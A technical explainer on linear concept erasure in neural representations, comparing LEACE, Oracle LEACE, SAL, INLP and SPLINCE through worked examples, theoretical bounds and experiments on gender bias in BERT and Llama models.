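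Holstege and colleagues point out that LEACE uses the smallest kernel that can guard the concept, and that its range is chosen only to reduce distortion. Their own method, SPLINCE, has the same kernel, but its range is chosen partly to preserve the covariance with a task label.

### When the smallest edit is large

The smallest edit that linearly erases a concept may still be large. Suppose the data are white, with variance 1 in every direction, and only the first coordinate covaries with the concept. LEACE then has to delete that coordinate, a mean squared change of 1, whether its correlation with the concept is 0.9 or 0.01. If the correlation is exactly zero, no edit is needed. The number of dimensions lost depends on the rank of Σ, the cross-covariance matrix between the data and the concept, and not on the size of its entries.

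This matters most for concepts with many components. LEACE also applies to continuous concepts, if guardedness means only that no linear predictor achieves a lower squared error than a constant. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) treats an expert model's entire embedding as the concept to erase from another embedding. In one of the paper's constructed cases, the covariance matrix Σ between the two embeddings is square and invertible. The only linear map P with PΣ = 0 is then the zero map, so LEACE erases everything, even though some of the covariances are small.

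Erasing a categorical concept with k classes removes at most k − 1 dimensions, because Σ has rank at most k − 1. For a two-valued concept in the smaller BERT, that is one dimension out of 768, though that dimension may carry much or little of the variance.

### Oracle LEACE

An eraser that knows the true label of every example can make a smaller edit. Oracle LEACE, also due to Belrose and colleagues, regresses the representation on the concept and subtracts the part that the regression explains:

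x′ = x − ΣΣ_ZZ⁺(z − E[Z]),

where Σ_ZZ is the covariance matrix of the concept labels. For a categorical concept, this shifts each class as a block until its mean matches the overall mean. The spread of each class around its mean does not change.

For a two-valued concept, the mean squared oracle edit is |s|²/Var(Z). The mean squared LEACE edit is larger by a factor of 1/R², where R² is the share of the variance of Z that a least-squares predictor explains from X. LEACE has to estimate the concept from the representation, and the poorer the estimate, the more unrelated variation it removes along with the concept. If the predictor explains a quarter of the variance, the mean squared LEACE edit is four times the oracle's. In the four-point example, X determines Z exactly, so R² = 1 and the two edits coincide.

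The smaller edit requires the concept label for every new input, so it can't be used when a deployed system lacks that label, such as an applicant's gender. EleutherAI, the research group that developed LEACE, warns that Oracle LEACE can make a concept easier to extract nonlinearly because the edit depends on the label, and advises against training deep networks on vectors edited this way.

This can happen even when the representation is a single number. Suppose there are two equally common groups, and the number is 1 for 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and 0 for everyone else. The best guess of the group from this number is right 60% of the time. The group means are 0.6 and 0.4, so Oracle LEACE subtracts 0.1 from every member of group A and adds 0.1 to every member of group B. The values are now −0.1 and 0.9 in group A, and 0.1 and 1.1 in group B. The means are equal, so the number linearly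 guards the group, but a nonlinear classifier can identify every person's group. Ordinary LEACE would replace every number with 0.5, which leaves no information about the group.

### Estimation error on new data

On new data the class means match only approximately. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found that when the concept has a strong linear signal, the remaining squared difference between the class means, measured in whitened coordinates, is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the size of the sample used to fit the eraser.

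For a two-valued concept, let Δ be the true difference between the class means and Δ + e the estimate, where e is the sampling error. The eraser P maps the estimate to zero, P(Δ + e) = 0. The difference remaining on new data is therefore PΔ = −Pe, which depends on the sampling error. With equally common classes and whitened data, each coordinate of e has variance of about 4/n, so the squared length of e is about 4d/n.

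Jin and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with 1,024 independent normal coordinates, in which the concept was the sign of the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate guards the concept perfectly. They instead used mean projection with an estimated difference between the means, then trained a new probe on 2,000 separate examples and tested it on another 2,000.

| Examples used to fit the eraser | Probe's AUROC after erasure |
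|---|---|
| 100 | 0.881 |
| 1,000 | 0.754 |
| 2,000 | 0.683 |
| 4,000 | 0.622 |
| 8,000 | 0.572 |
| True direction known | 0.499 |

The true difference between the means in this simulation has a length of about 1.6. With 100 examples, the errors in the other 1,023 coordinates have a combined length of about 6.4, so the eraser removes a direction that is mostly noise. With 8,000 examples, that combined length falls to about 0.7, which is smaller than the true difference but still large enough for a probe to use.

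LEACE showed the same pattern on V-JEPA 2 features when fitted with a shrinkage estimate of the covariance matrix, which pulls the estimate towards a multiple of the identity to reduce noise. For contact between hands and objects in images, the AUROC of a new probe fell from 0.876 with 100 examples to 0.647 with 6,000. For the moment of touch in videos, it fell from 0.927 with 100 examples to 0.626 with 4,000. Neither score came close to chance, so a few thousand examples were not enough to hide a concept from a new probe in a representation with about a thousand dimensions.

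Larger datasets reduce the problem. The INLP experiments on *Bias in Bios* had 255,710 training biographies and 768 dimensions, so 4d/n is about 0.012 and the remaining difference between the gender means would be about 0.11 standard deviations. If the two groups are roughly normal with equal spread, the best linear probe would have an AUROC of only about 0.53. In experiments of that size, estimation error should affect the results little, provided that the new data come from the same distribution.

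If a researcher fits the eraser and trains the probe on the same examples, the test hides the error completely. The class means in the probe's training data are then exactly equal, so the best linear probe is a constant and its AUROC is exactly 0.5 on any test set. Jin and colleagues treat this result as a check on the algebra, not as evidence of erasure. A meaningful test needs separate examples for fitting the eraser, training the probe and evaluating the probe.

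### Vectors that grow

Unlike an orthogonal projection, an oblique one can make a vector longer. In the four-point example, LEACE moves (1, 0) to (1, 1), increasing its length from 1 to 1.41. For a two-valued concept and centred data, the largest factor by which length can increase is 1/cos θ, where θ is the angle between s and S⁻¹s. This factor is large when the best classifier for the concept relies on directions of low variance that are almost at right angles to the difference between the class means.

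Belrose and colleagues ran into trouble with this when they applied LEACE at every layer of language models. At certain layers of some models, the vectors grew out of control until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. SAL never caused this problem, although on average it did more damage to the models' predictions. They therefore combined the two methods. If the total variance after the edit, tr(PΣ_XXPᵀ), is larger than it was before, they replace the LEACE matrix P with

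P′ = αP + (1 − α)Q,

where Q is the SAL projection and α is the solution of a quadratic equation that makes the total variance the same as before the edit. The mixture still guards the concept, because both PΣ and QΣ are zero. Its mean squared edit is no larger than that of SAL, because squared error is convex. In the four-point example, a mixture would place the points on a line of slope α, at a cost of 1 + (1 − α)², which lies between the costs of the two methods. The authors report that this stopped the divergence in practice.

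With exact covariances, the correction should never be needed. LEACE replaces each coordinate with its perpendicular projection in the covariance geometry, which cannot increase the coordinate's variance, so the total variance should never rise on the data used to fit the eraser. The test can trigger only if the computed matrix differs from the exact solution. Numerical error is a likely cause, since whitening divides by the standard deviation in each direction and so magnifies small errors in directions that hardly vary. Even an exact LEACE matrix limits growth only on average over the fitting data, and an unusual input can still grow by the full factor of 1/cos θ at each layer.

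## What a minimal edit implies for a refitted or a frozen classifier

LEACE changes the vectors as little as possible for an affine map that removes all linear information about the concept. This does not help a head retrained on the edited vectors, because its performance depends on which directions the eraser deletes, not how far the vectors move. It does help a frozen head, because the smallest edit to the vectors also changes the head's scores the least.

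### Refitting after projections with the same kernel

Holstege and colleagues proved that if two projections have the same kernel, a linear head refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes identical predictions after either one.

Let P and Q be the two projections. For any vector x, the difference x − Px lies in the kernel of P, because P(x − Px) = Px − Px = 0. Q has the same kernel, so it also maps this difference to zero, and therefore

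Qx = Q(Px).

By the same argument, Px = P(Qx). Each projection maps the other's output to its own, so an invertible linear map connects the two ranges. A head with weights w gives Qx the score wᵀQx = (Qᵀw)ᵀPx, which is the score that a head with weights Qᵀw gives Px. Linear heads can therefore produce the same scores after either edit. If the training loss has a unique minimum, the two refitted heads agree on every input, including new ones.

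In the four-point example, mean projection maps each point to (X₁, 0) and LEACE maps it to (X₁, X₁). A head can compute the score X₁ with weights (1, 0) after mean projection and (½, ½) after LEACE.

LEACE, full-rank SAL and SPLINCE have the same kernel, so a refitted head performs equally well after any of them, whatever the concept. The same is true of mean projection when the concept is binary. Some of these methods add a constant to the edited vectors, but the head's intercept absorbs it.

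In practice, there may be no unique minimum. Logistic regression has no minimum when a linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly, because larger weights always lower the loss. Perfect separation is common when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Gradient descent then moves towards the boundary with the largest margin. That margin depends on distances, which differ between the two ranges. Stopping training early can also leave the heads with different predictions.

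### Why a larger kernel cannot help

Holstege and colleagues compared projections with equal kernels, but half of their argument also holds when the kernels differ. It implies a corollary that their paper does not state.

Let P be a projection whose kernel is exactly the column space of Σ, such as LEACE, and let r(x) = Qx + b be any other affine edit that guards the concept. The kernel of Q must contain the column space of Σ. The difference x − Px lies in that space, so Q maps it to zero and Qx = Q(Px). Every head on the vectors Qx + b therefore has an equivalent on the vectors Px. The converse fails if Q deletes additional directions. So no affine guard can give a refitted linear head a lower expected loss than a guard with the minimal kernel, for any task or loss function.

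This result covers INLP once it has run for enough rounds to guard the concept. After an unregularised refit, INLP at best matches LEACE, and it does worse if the extra directions it removed were useful. In the four-point example, INLP deletes X₁, which LEACE preserves.

An eraser that leaves part of the concept linearly predictable can preserve more task performance. For example, when the task is to predict the vertical coordinate, X₂ = X₁ + Z, a linear head can explain half of the variance of X₂ after LEACE and 90% after a single round of INLP. The INLP figure is higher because the edited representation still contains part of the concept, which helps predict X₂. A comparison of task performance between LEACE and INLP is therefore informative only if it includes how well a new probe can predict the concept after each edit.

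The corollary concerns expected loss, not test accuracy. Cross-entropy penalises a few confident mistakes more than many narrow ones, so the head with the lowest loss may not make the fewest errors. A head trained on a small sample may also overfit less when it has fewer dimensions to use. INLP can therefore beat LEACE on a particular test set, but this would not show that INLP's vectors contain more linearly usable information about the task.

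### The exact cost under squared loss

For squared loss, the cost of a minimal-kernel guard has a simple formula. Let Y be a numerical task label and Z a two-valued concept, and let Ŷ and Ẑ be their best linear predictions from the original representation X. R² is the share of the variance of Y that Ŷ explains, and r is the correlation between Ŷ and Ẑ. After erasure, the best linear head explains the share

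R²(1 − r²).

Guardedness makes every linear score that a head can produce after the edit uncorrelated with Z. The edit also preserves every linear function of X that was already uncorrelated with Z, because it moves points only along the columns of Σ, and such a function is constant in those directions. Refitting the head therefore means finding the best predictor of Y among the linear functions of X that are uncorrelated with Z.

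The error Z − Ẑ is uncorrelated with every linear function of X, so being uncorrelated with Z is the same as being uncorrelated with Ẑ. Similarly, the linear function that best predicts Y is the one closest to Ŷ. The solution is to subtract from Ŷ the part that Ẑ explains:

Ŷ − βẐ, where β = Cov(Ŷ, Ẑ)/Var(Ẑ).

The remainder has 1 − r² times the variance of Ŷ, which gives the formula. If the concept has more than two values, r² is the share of the variance of Ŷ that the linear predictions of all the class indicators jointly explain.

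If R² is 0.6 and the correlation r between the two predictions is 0.3, the refitted head still explains 0.546 of the variance after erasure. If r is 0.9, it explains only 0.114. Erasure removes little of the explained variance when the correlation is weak, but the loss grows quickly as r approaches 1.

The correlation r is between the predictions of Y and Z, not between the labels. The two correlations are equal if X predicts both labels perfectly, but otherwise they can differ widely. Suppose Y and Z are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the representation is the single number X = Y + Z. Both best predictions are then X/2, so r = 1. X explains half of the variance of Y before erasure and none afterwards, because a guard has to delete X. Balancing a dataset so that men and women are equally common in each profession therefore does not guarantee that gender can be erased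 without making profession harder to predict, because the network may still encode both along the same directions.

The size of a LEACE edit does not determine how much task information is lost. Measured in Mahalanobis distance, the mean squared edit always equals the number of dimensions removed. For a two-valued concept and 768-dimensional vectors with an invertible covariance matrix, it is 1 out of a total variance of 768, whether the task loses nothing or everything. Euclidean distance does not measure the loss either. If the concept and the task share one coordinate, dividing that coordinate by 100 makes the mean squared edit 10,000 times smaller, but the loss of task information stays the same because an unregularised head could compensate by multiplying the corresponding weight by 100.

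### Refitting with a penalty

A penalty on large weights makes the range matter, because the two heads in the proof produce the same scores with weights of different lengths. In the four-point example, the score X₁ requires weights of squared length 1 after mean projection and ½ after LEACE. If the head is fitted to predict X₁ by least squares, with the squared length of the weights added to the loss, the best score is X₁/2 after mean projection and 2X₁/3 after LEACE.

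Both scores have the correct sign, so the decisions are the same in this simple case. With many features, a penalty can shrink some weights more than others, which changes the features' relative influence and can change the decisions. The penalty favours features that vary widely in the edited vectors, because these need only small weights. A range that preserves the scale of task-relevant features can therefore help a penalised head.

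Holstege and colleagues checked this on *Bias in Bios* by varying the strength of the penalty and comparing SPLINCE with LEACE and SAL. The differences in accuracy shrank as the penalty weakened, and were indistinguishable from zero at a strength of 0.0001. The advantage of one range over another in such an experiment thus comes from the eraser interacting with the penalty, and a different penalty could change its size.

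### What a frozen head keeps

A frozen head with weights w cannot adjust them to the new range. Two projections P and Q give the same predictions only if wᵀ(P − Q)x is zero for every input x, which is unlikely unless the projections were designed for that head.

In the four-point example, a head with weights (0.1, 1) predicts the sign of X₁ from the score 0.1X₁ + X₂, which equals 1.1X₁ + Z. Before erasure, it classifies all four points correctly, but two of them only narrowly, with scores of 0.1 and −0.1. The margin, which is the score multiplied by the correct sign, becomes 0.1 for every point after mean projection and 1.1 after LEACE.

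| Edit | Score of the frozen head | Mean squared change in score | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1X₁ + Z | 0 | 0.380 |
| LEACE | 1.1X₁ | 1 | 0.287 |
| Mean projection | 0.1X₁ | 2 | 0.644 |
| INLP, two rounds | 0 | 2.21 | 0.693 |

Accuracy is still 100% after both LEACE and mean projection, but after mean projection the loss is close to 0.693, the loss from giving each class a probability of 50%. Mean projection also makes the predictions fragile. If the head added 0.2 to every score, all four scores would be positive after mean projection and accuracy would fall to 50%, while after LEACE it would stay at 100%.

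LEACE's advantage in the mean squared change in score holds for any head. The LEACE edit is the smallest for every positive semidefinite matrix M, including M = wwᵀ, for which the cost is

E[(wᵀr(X) − wᵀX)²].

Of all affine guards, LEACE causes the smallest mean squared change in the score of every linear head, and it is computed without the head's weights. If a head has several classes, the same is true of each class's score. This is the strongest protection a minimal edit gives a frozen classifier.

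The guarantee is especially useful if the head was originally fitted by least squares. Its score is then Ŷ, and LEACE replaces it with Ŷ − βẐ, the closest linear function that is uncorrelated with Z. A head refitted after LEACE would compute exactly the same function, so refitting brings no improvement, and no other affine guard can give the frozen head a lower squared error on the same distribution. Classification heads usually minimise cross-entropy instead, so for them this result is only a guide.

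Results from Holstege and colleagues on all 28 professions in *Bias in Bios* are consistent with it. With a frozen head, accuracy was 81.31% before erasure, 81.07% after LEACE and 78.35% after SAL. After refitting, LEACE reached 81.62% and SAL 81.47%, a difference well within the variation across three random seeds. SAL had kept the information about professions, but in a form the frozen head could not fully use.

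LEACE changes a head's scores as little as possible, which may not be best for the task. A head with weights (1, −2) gives the four points the score −X₁ − 2Z and gets two of the four signs of X₁ right. LEACE changes the score to −X₁, which is wrong for every point, while mean projection changes it to X₁, which is right for every point. No sensible training procedure would produce this head for this task, but a head trained on one distribution may fit another poorly, and then the smallest change in its scores need not be the most useful one. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when the choice of range will matter and when SPLINCE should outperform LEACE.

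The guarantee also covers only linear heads attached directly to the edited vectors. If the edit takes place in an earlier layer, the nonlinear layers after it can amplify or shrink a small change before it reaches the output.

### Equal decision rates force errors

Work on fairness offers another lower bound on the cost of removing a concept, which applies to decisions instead of scores. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, considered a classifier that makes positive decisions at the same rate in two groups, a condition called demographic parity. They proved that if the groups' base rates, the true shares of positive cases, are p₀ and p₁, the classifier's error rates in the two groups satisfy

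error₀ + error₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

If a share p of a group is truly positive and a classifier labels a share q positive, it must be wrong about at least |p − q| of the group. If q is the same in both groups, their error rates sum to at least |p₀ − q| + |p₁ − q|, which is at least |p₀ − p₁| by the triangle inequality.

Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another are qualified for a job. An employer who selects half of each group must wrongly reject at least 30% of the first group and wrongly accept at least 30% of the second. Selecting 80% of each group would allow perfect decisions in the first group, but the employer would wrongly accept at least 60% of the second. In both cases the two groups' error rates add up to at least 60 percentage points, so at least one group has an error rate of 30% or more.

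Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on 1994 census data, using a neural network to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so under exact demographic parity the error rates for men and women must sum to at least 0.197. They trained the network against an adversary trained to predict gender from the network's last hidden layer. Without the adversary, the error rates summed to 0.275 and the decision rates differed by 0.189. With a moderately strong adversary, the difference in decision rates fell to 0.032 and the error sum rose only to 0.295. Making the adversary ten times stronger reduced the difference only to 0.028 but raised the error sum to 0.360.

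The bound was therefore not the main source of error in this experiment. When the decision rates differ by g, the bound weakens to |p₀ − p₁| − g, which is 0.165 for the moderate adversary and 0.169 for the strong one. Since the bound hardly changed, most of the extra damage from the stronger adversary must have come from the training method.

### Why linear guardedness does not trigger the bound

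Linear guardedness equalises average scores but not the decisions that a threshold produces, so the groups' decision rates can still differ.

We can represent each job applicant in the two earlier groups by one number. In the first group, the 80% who are qualified have the value 1 and the others have −4. In the second, the 20% who are qualified have the value 4 and the others have −1. Both groups have a mean of zero, so the number linearly guards group membership. Yet the rule "positive means qualified" makes no mistakes. It selects 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, so the bound does not apply, because it requires equal decision rates.

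A version of the bound does apply to the scores themselves. If a head's linear score estimates a label of 0 or 1, guardedness gives both groups the same average score, and the argument above works with average absolute error in place of the error rate. Erasure can make a head's estimates worse without making its decisions worse. In this example, the two groups' average absolute errors sum to at least 0.6 for every linear score, but thresholding one of those scores gives perfect decisions.

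Zhao and Gordon also proved a bound that depends on the representation. The summed error rates are at least |p₀ − p₁| minus the total variation distance between the distributions of the two groups' vectors. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In the applicant example it is 1, because no value occurs in both groups, so the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The bound becomes informative only if the eraser makes the whole distributions similar, not just their means.

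The true positive rate (TPR) gap is a different measure of fairness, and the bound does not imply that reducing it must lower accuracy. A perfect classifier has a TPR of 100% in every group, so its gap is zero even if the base rates differ.

### Information limits on perfect erasure

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) examines the stricter goal of hiding a concept from every classifier, including nonlinear ones. It measures the cost in bits. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to specify which representation occurred, and the mutual information I(X′; X) is the number of bits that the erased vector X′ provides about the original. Erasure is perfect if I(X′; Z) = 0. The paper assumes that there are finitely many possible representations, that no representation occurs with two different concept values, and that the eraser sees only X. It proves that perfect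 erasure then requires

I(X′; X) ≤ H(X | Z),

where H(X | Z) is the entropy of the representation that remains once the concept is known.

Because X′ depends on the concept Z only through X, the information X′ provides about X is the sum of what it provides about Z and what it provides about X once Z is known. Perfect erasure makes the first term zero, and the second cannot exceed H(X | Z), which equals H(X) − H(Z) because X determines Z under the paper's assumptions. Perfect erasure therefore removes at least H(Z) of the information about X, which is one bit for two equally common groups.

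The four-point example reaches this limit. Specifying one of four equally likely points takes two bits. LEACE and mean projection both erase the concept perfectly here, and each leaves two distinguishable locations, or one bit, while two rounds of INLP leave no bits.

According to the paper, an eraser can reach the limit if the groups' distributions are the same up to a relabelling of the representations. The eraser then pairs each representation in one group with an equally probable one in the other and merges them. The paper regards the limit as unattainable when the distributions differ, but a randomised eraser can attain it. Suppose one group has two representations with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and the other has two with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Let the eraser have three outputs, with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 in both groups:

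- In the first group, one representation always produces the first output, and the other produces the second or third.
- In the second group, the common representation produces the first or second output, and the rare one always produces the third.

The output provides no information about the group, but anyone who knows both can recover the original representation, which is the paper's condition for equality.

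By the same reasoning, an imperfect eraser that keeps u bits about the representation X must leak at least u − H(X | Z) bits about the concept Z. Deleting one direction out of 768 will rarely make the vectors of two different texts coincide, so on a typical finite dataset LEACE keeps all H(X) bits and, by this measure, leaks the whole concept. However, the measure includes what a classifier could recover by memorising every vector in the dataset. A classifier trained on some texts and tested on others may recover much less.

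In the paper's experiments with synthetic three-dimensional points, INLP and LEACE retained much of the original information but left the concept available to nonlinear classifiers. Two nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, hid the concept better but lost much more information. The paper's own method hid the concept and reached the limit when the groups had matching distributions. It requires knowing those distributions, which must be estimated from samples for real embeddings. *LEACE* conjectures that hiding a concept from all nonlinear classifiers without destroying other information is intractable unless the process that generated the data is known in detail.

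The limit H(X | Z) counts every bit of information about the representation, whether or not it is relevant to the main task. If the task label is identical to the concept, perfect erasure leaves no information about the task, even though it may preserve many other distinctions between the vectors. If the label is independent of the concept, some eraser may preserve all information about the task, but the limit alone does not guarantee that one exists.

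## Accuracy when the task and the concept are correlated

Erasing a concept lowers task accuracy more when the concept helps to predict the task label. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this for INLP in a controlled experiment with tweets. The task was to distinguish happy tweets from sad ones, with labels based on emoji. The concept was whether a tweet was in African American English or Standard American English, which served as a proxy for the author's race. The researchers kept both sentiment and dialect evenly split and varied only how much they overlapped. At a ratio of 0.7, for example, African American English made up 70% of the happy tweets and 30% of the sad ones.

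The vectors came from a small network with one hidden layer, placed on top of DeepMoji, a network trained to predict the emoji in millions of tweets. INLP was applied to the hidden layer, and the final linear layer was then refitted.

| Ratio | Accuracy before and after INLP | TPR gap before and after | Estimated accuracy without the correlation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.19, 0.16 | 0.76, 0.75 |
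| 0.6 | 0.78, 0.74 | 0.29, 0.22 | 0.75, 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.81, 0.66 | 0.38, 0.24 | 0.73, 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.84, 0.67 | 0.45, 0.15 | 0.71, 0.63 |

Before erasure, accuracy rose with the ratio, which suggests that the test tweets had the same correlation as the training tweets. If so, a classifier that used only dialect would be right 80% of the time at a ratio of 0.8. Removing this shortcut would lower accuracy even if the eraser left all information about sentiment intact.

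A test set without the correlation separates the two effects. If each dialect is equally common among happy and sad tweets, dialect alone predicts sentiment no better than chance, so losing the shortcut cannot explain a drop in accuracy. The published results do not include such a test, but the TPR gaps allow an estimate. Let q be the ratio, a the accuracy on tweets whose dialect fits the pattern, and b the accuracy on the others. Overall accuracy is then qa + (1 − q)b, and the gap is a − b. Accuracy on a balanced test set would be

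(a + b)/2 = accuracy − (q − ½) × gap.

The last column of the table uses this formula, which assumes that the test tweets have the stated ratio and that the gap is similar for happy and sad tweets. On this estimate, about half of the 17-point drop at a ratio of 0.8 is damage, and the rest comes from losing the shortcut. At 0.7, damage accounts for 12 of the 15 points. By the same calculation, accuracy at 0.8 fell from 93% to 70% on tweets that fit the pattern and rose from 48% to 55% on the others.

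Running INLP for too long may have caused much of the damage. Ravfogel and colleagues found that, at a ratio of 0.8, the gap shrank greatly during the first 180 rounds while accuracy hardly fell. By the formula above, accuracy without the correlation must have risen over those rounds.

### How guardedness shifts the scores

Some damage is unavoidable for any method that guards the concept over the whole dataset. Suppose a linear head scores examples for a two-class task, and positive examples score d higher than negative ones on average in both concept groups. Let π₀ and π₁ be the shares of positives in the two groups, and m₀ and m₁ the average scores of their negatives. The groups' overall averages are m₀ + π₀d and m₁ + π₁d. Guardedness makes them equal, so, as He and colleagues showed,

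m₁ − m₀ = −(π₁ − π₀)d.

The group with more positives therefore receives lower scores than the other group for examples of the same class.

Suppose a dataset of biographies contains equally many men and women, and 90% of the men but only 10% of the women are professors. Let d be the difference in average score between professors and other people of the same gender. Linear erasure makes the average scores of men and women equal, so men must score 0.8d lower than women with the same label. If women who are not professors score 0 on average, female professors score d, male professors 0.2d, and men who are not professors −0.8d. Male professors and women who are not professors make up 90% of the dataset, but their average scores now differ by only 0.2d. Before erasure, these two groups would have been the easiest to separate for a head that used gender as a shortcut.

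The shift remains on a test set without the correlation because the eraser and the head are unchanged. The shift can still be an improvement if the original head relied on gender more strongly in the opposite direction.

The damage in the tweet experiment is more likely due to the many extra directions that INLP removes. The shift does not explain it, because Ravfogel and colleagues used the variant of INLP that works within one task class at a time, and equalising the dialects' averages within each class does not require a shift.

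### Keeping the covariance with the task

SPLINCE, which an earlier version of its paper called SPLICE, uses the task labels to choose the range of the projection. Σ is again the covariance of the representation with the concept, and Σ_XY is its covariance with the task label. Holstege and colleagues looked for the affine edit with the smallest mean squared change that satisfies two conditions:

- PΣ = 0, which guards the concept.
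- PΣ_XY = Σ_XY, which leaves the covariance with the task unchanged.

For centred data, the solution is

P = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW,

where W is the whitening matrix. The columns of U are an orthonormal basis for all directions perpendicular to WΣ. The columns of V are an orthonormal basis for the space that contains WΣ_XY and every direction perpendicular to both WΣ and WΣ_XY. The formula whitens the data, moves each point along the concept directions until it lies in the space spanned by V, and undoes the whitening. If V spans the same space as U, the result is LEACE.

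SPLINCE and LEACE give the same result when WΣ and WΣ_XY are perpendicular, meaning the best linear predictions of the task and the concept are uncorrelated. It isn't enough for Σ and Σ_XY to be perpendicular before whitening. If the task in the four-point example is to predict the horizontal coordinate X₁, then Σ is (0, 1) and Σ_XY is (1, 1). These are 45 degrees apart but become perpendicular after whitening, so SPLINCE and LEACE both map each point to (X₁, X₁).

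LEACE and SPLINCE give different results if the task is to predict the vertical coordinate, X₂ = X₁ + Z. For this task, Σ_XY is (1, 2), and SPLINCE maps each point to (X₁, 2X₁). The covariance of the vertical coordinate with the task is 2 before erasure, 1 after LEACE and 2 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE keeps the covariance at 2 by doubling the contribution of X₁, since the contribution of Z has to be removed. The mean squared edit is 1 for LEACE and 2 for SPLINCE.

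The same thing happens for any numerical task and two-valued concept. Let r again be the correlation between the best linear predictions of the two labels. SPLINCE starts from the LEACE result and adds a multiple of the surviving task prediction along the direction Σ. This added signal is uncorrelated with the concept, so the representation remains guarded. In squared Mahalanobis distance, the average edit is

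1/(1 − r²),

compared with 1 for LEACE. It is 5.3 when r is 0.9 and about 50 when r is 0.99. At r = ±1 there is no solution, because P would have to delete and preserve the same direction. With several classes or concepts, SPLINCE fails whenever the column spaces of WΣ and WΣ_XY share a direction.

Holstege and colleagues made this amplification visible by applying SPLINCE to the pixels of celebrity photographs. The concept was smiling, the task was detecting glasses, and the two labels were strongly correlated. SPLINCE tended to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without them.

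### Refitted heads and worst-group accuracy

For their main classification test, Holstege and colleagues reduced *Bias in Bios* to a two-class task, professor or not, and erased gender. In the 75,000 training biographies, they varied the combined share of male professors and female non-professors from 50% to 90%. In the 25,000 test biographies, profession and gender were uncorrelated.

They reported overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy for any combination of task label and concept value. A head that uses gender as a shortcut might do well on male professors but badly on female ones. Worst-group accuracy reveals this failure even when overall accuracy is high.

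They fine-tuned BERT with three random seeds, each time erasing gender from its last layer and refitting the head with a penalty on large weights. They ran a similar experiment with five seeds on classifying English, German and French comments as toxic, with language as the concept to erase. In the most correlated setting, 1,500 of 1,666 English training texts were toxic, compared with 83 of 833 in each of the other languages.

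On both datasets, SPLINCE had higher overall and worst-group accuracy than LEACE and SAL when the correlation was strong. At the 90% setting for biographies, LEACE preserved 7% of the squared length of Σ_XY and SAL preserved 0.1%. SPLINCE preserves all of it by design.

These percentages exaggerate the loss of information, because an unpenalised head would make the same predictions after all three projections. LEACE and SAL mostly left the task signal too small for a penalised head to use fully. The training procedure may have added to the difference, since it started from the original head's weights and stopped after at most 1,000 passes through the data. SPLINCE can still help someone who refits a head this way.

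### Frozen heads in Llama models

Holstege and colleagues also tested SPLINCE on three of Meta's Llama language models without retraining the last layer. The models continued short prompts such as "The plumber wanted that". Each of 320 professions has two scores. The stereotype score is high for professions people associate with men, such as plumber, and the factual score is high for words that refer to men by definition, such as waiter as opposed to waitress. They tried to erase the stereotype score while preserving the covariance with the factual score.

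They measured how much more likely each model was to continue with "he" than with "she", and fitted a linear regression of the log-odds on the two scores. The table gives the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he". A factor of 1 means no effect.

| Model | Score | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
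| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 5.90 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Factual | 20.20 | 4.81 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 3.50 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

All three methods greatly reduced the effect of stereotypes. SPLINCE left a significantly larger factual effect than LEACE in every model, but it also changed the size of that effect. In Llama 2 7B, it raised the factor from 15.71 to 24.27, an increase of about 54%. LEACE preserved the model's behaviour better in both Llama 2 models, and SPLINCE did better only in Llama 3 8B.

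The overshoot occurs because SPLINCE preserves the covariance between the last-layer vector and the factual score on the training prompts. The log-odds are a linear function of that vector, so their covariance with the factual score also stays the same. If the factual and stereotype scores are positively correlated in those prompts, part of the original covariance came from stereotypes. Once SPLINCE removes that part, the factual effect has to grow to keep the total constant. A positive correlation would also explain why every stereotype factor is below 1. To make the log-odds uncorrelated with the stereotype score, an eraser has to offset the factual effect with a negative stereotype effect, just as it lowers the scores of men in the professor example.

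In Llama 3 8B the factual effect fell even after SPLINCE. Estimation error may be the reason, since the covariance is preserved only on the data used to fit the projection. The 2,409 training prompts were fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of the model's vectors and contained only 219 professions. The test prompts used other professions, chosen so that the two scores were uncorrelated.

Another test used *Winobias*, a set of sentences that each contain two professions and a pronoun. The model must name the profession that the pronoun refers to. The correct answer matches the gender stereotype in half of the 792 test sentences and goes against it in the other half. Holstege and colleagues erased the distinction between the two kinds of sentence and preserved the covariance with the correct profession. In two of the three Llama models, SPLINCE raised accuracy more than LEACE or SAL did, mainly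 on the sentences that go against the stereotype.

### Distortion in earlier layers

SPLINCE preserves the covariance even when that requires a larger edit. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that this can distort the vectors, and they examined the distortion by erasing at earlier layers.

The BERT experiments edited one layer at a time and kept all later layers frozen. SPLINCE outperformed the other projections in the later layers when profession and gender were strongly correlated. The methods differed less in layers 7 to 10, probably because there was less covariance to remove or preserve. At the 90% setting, the length of the covariance vector for gender was 0.32 to 0.43 in those layers and 1.81 in layer 12. For profession, it was 0.28 to 0.36 in those layers and 1.85 in layer 12.

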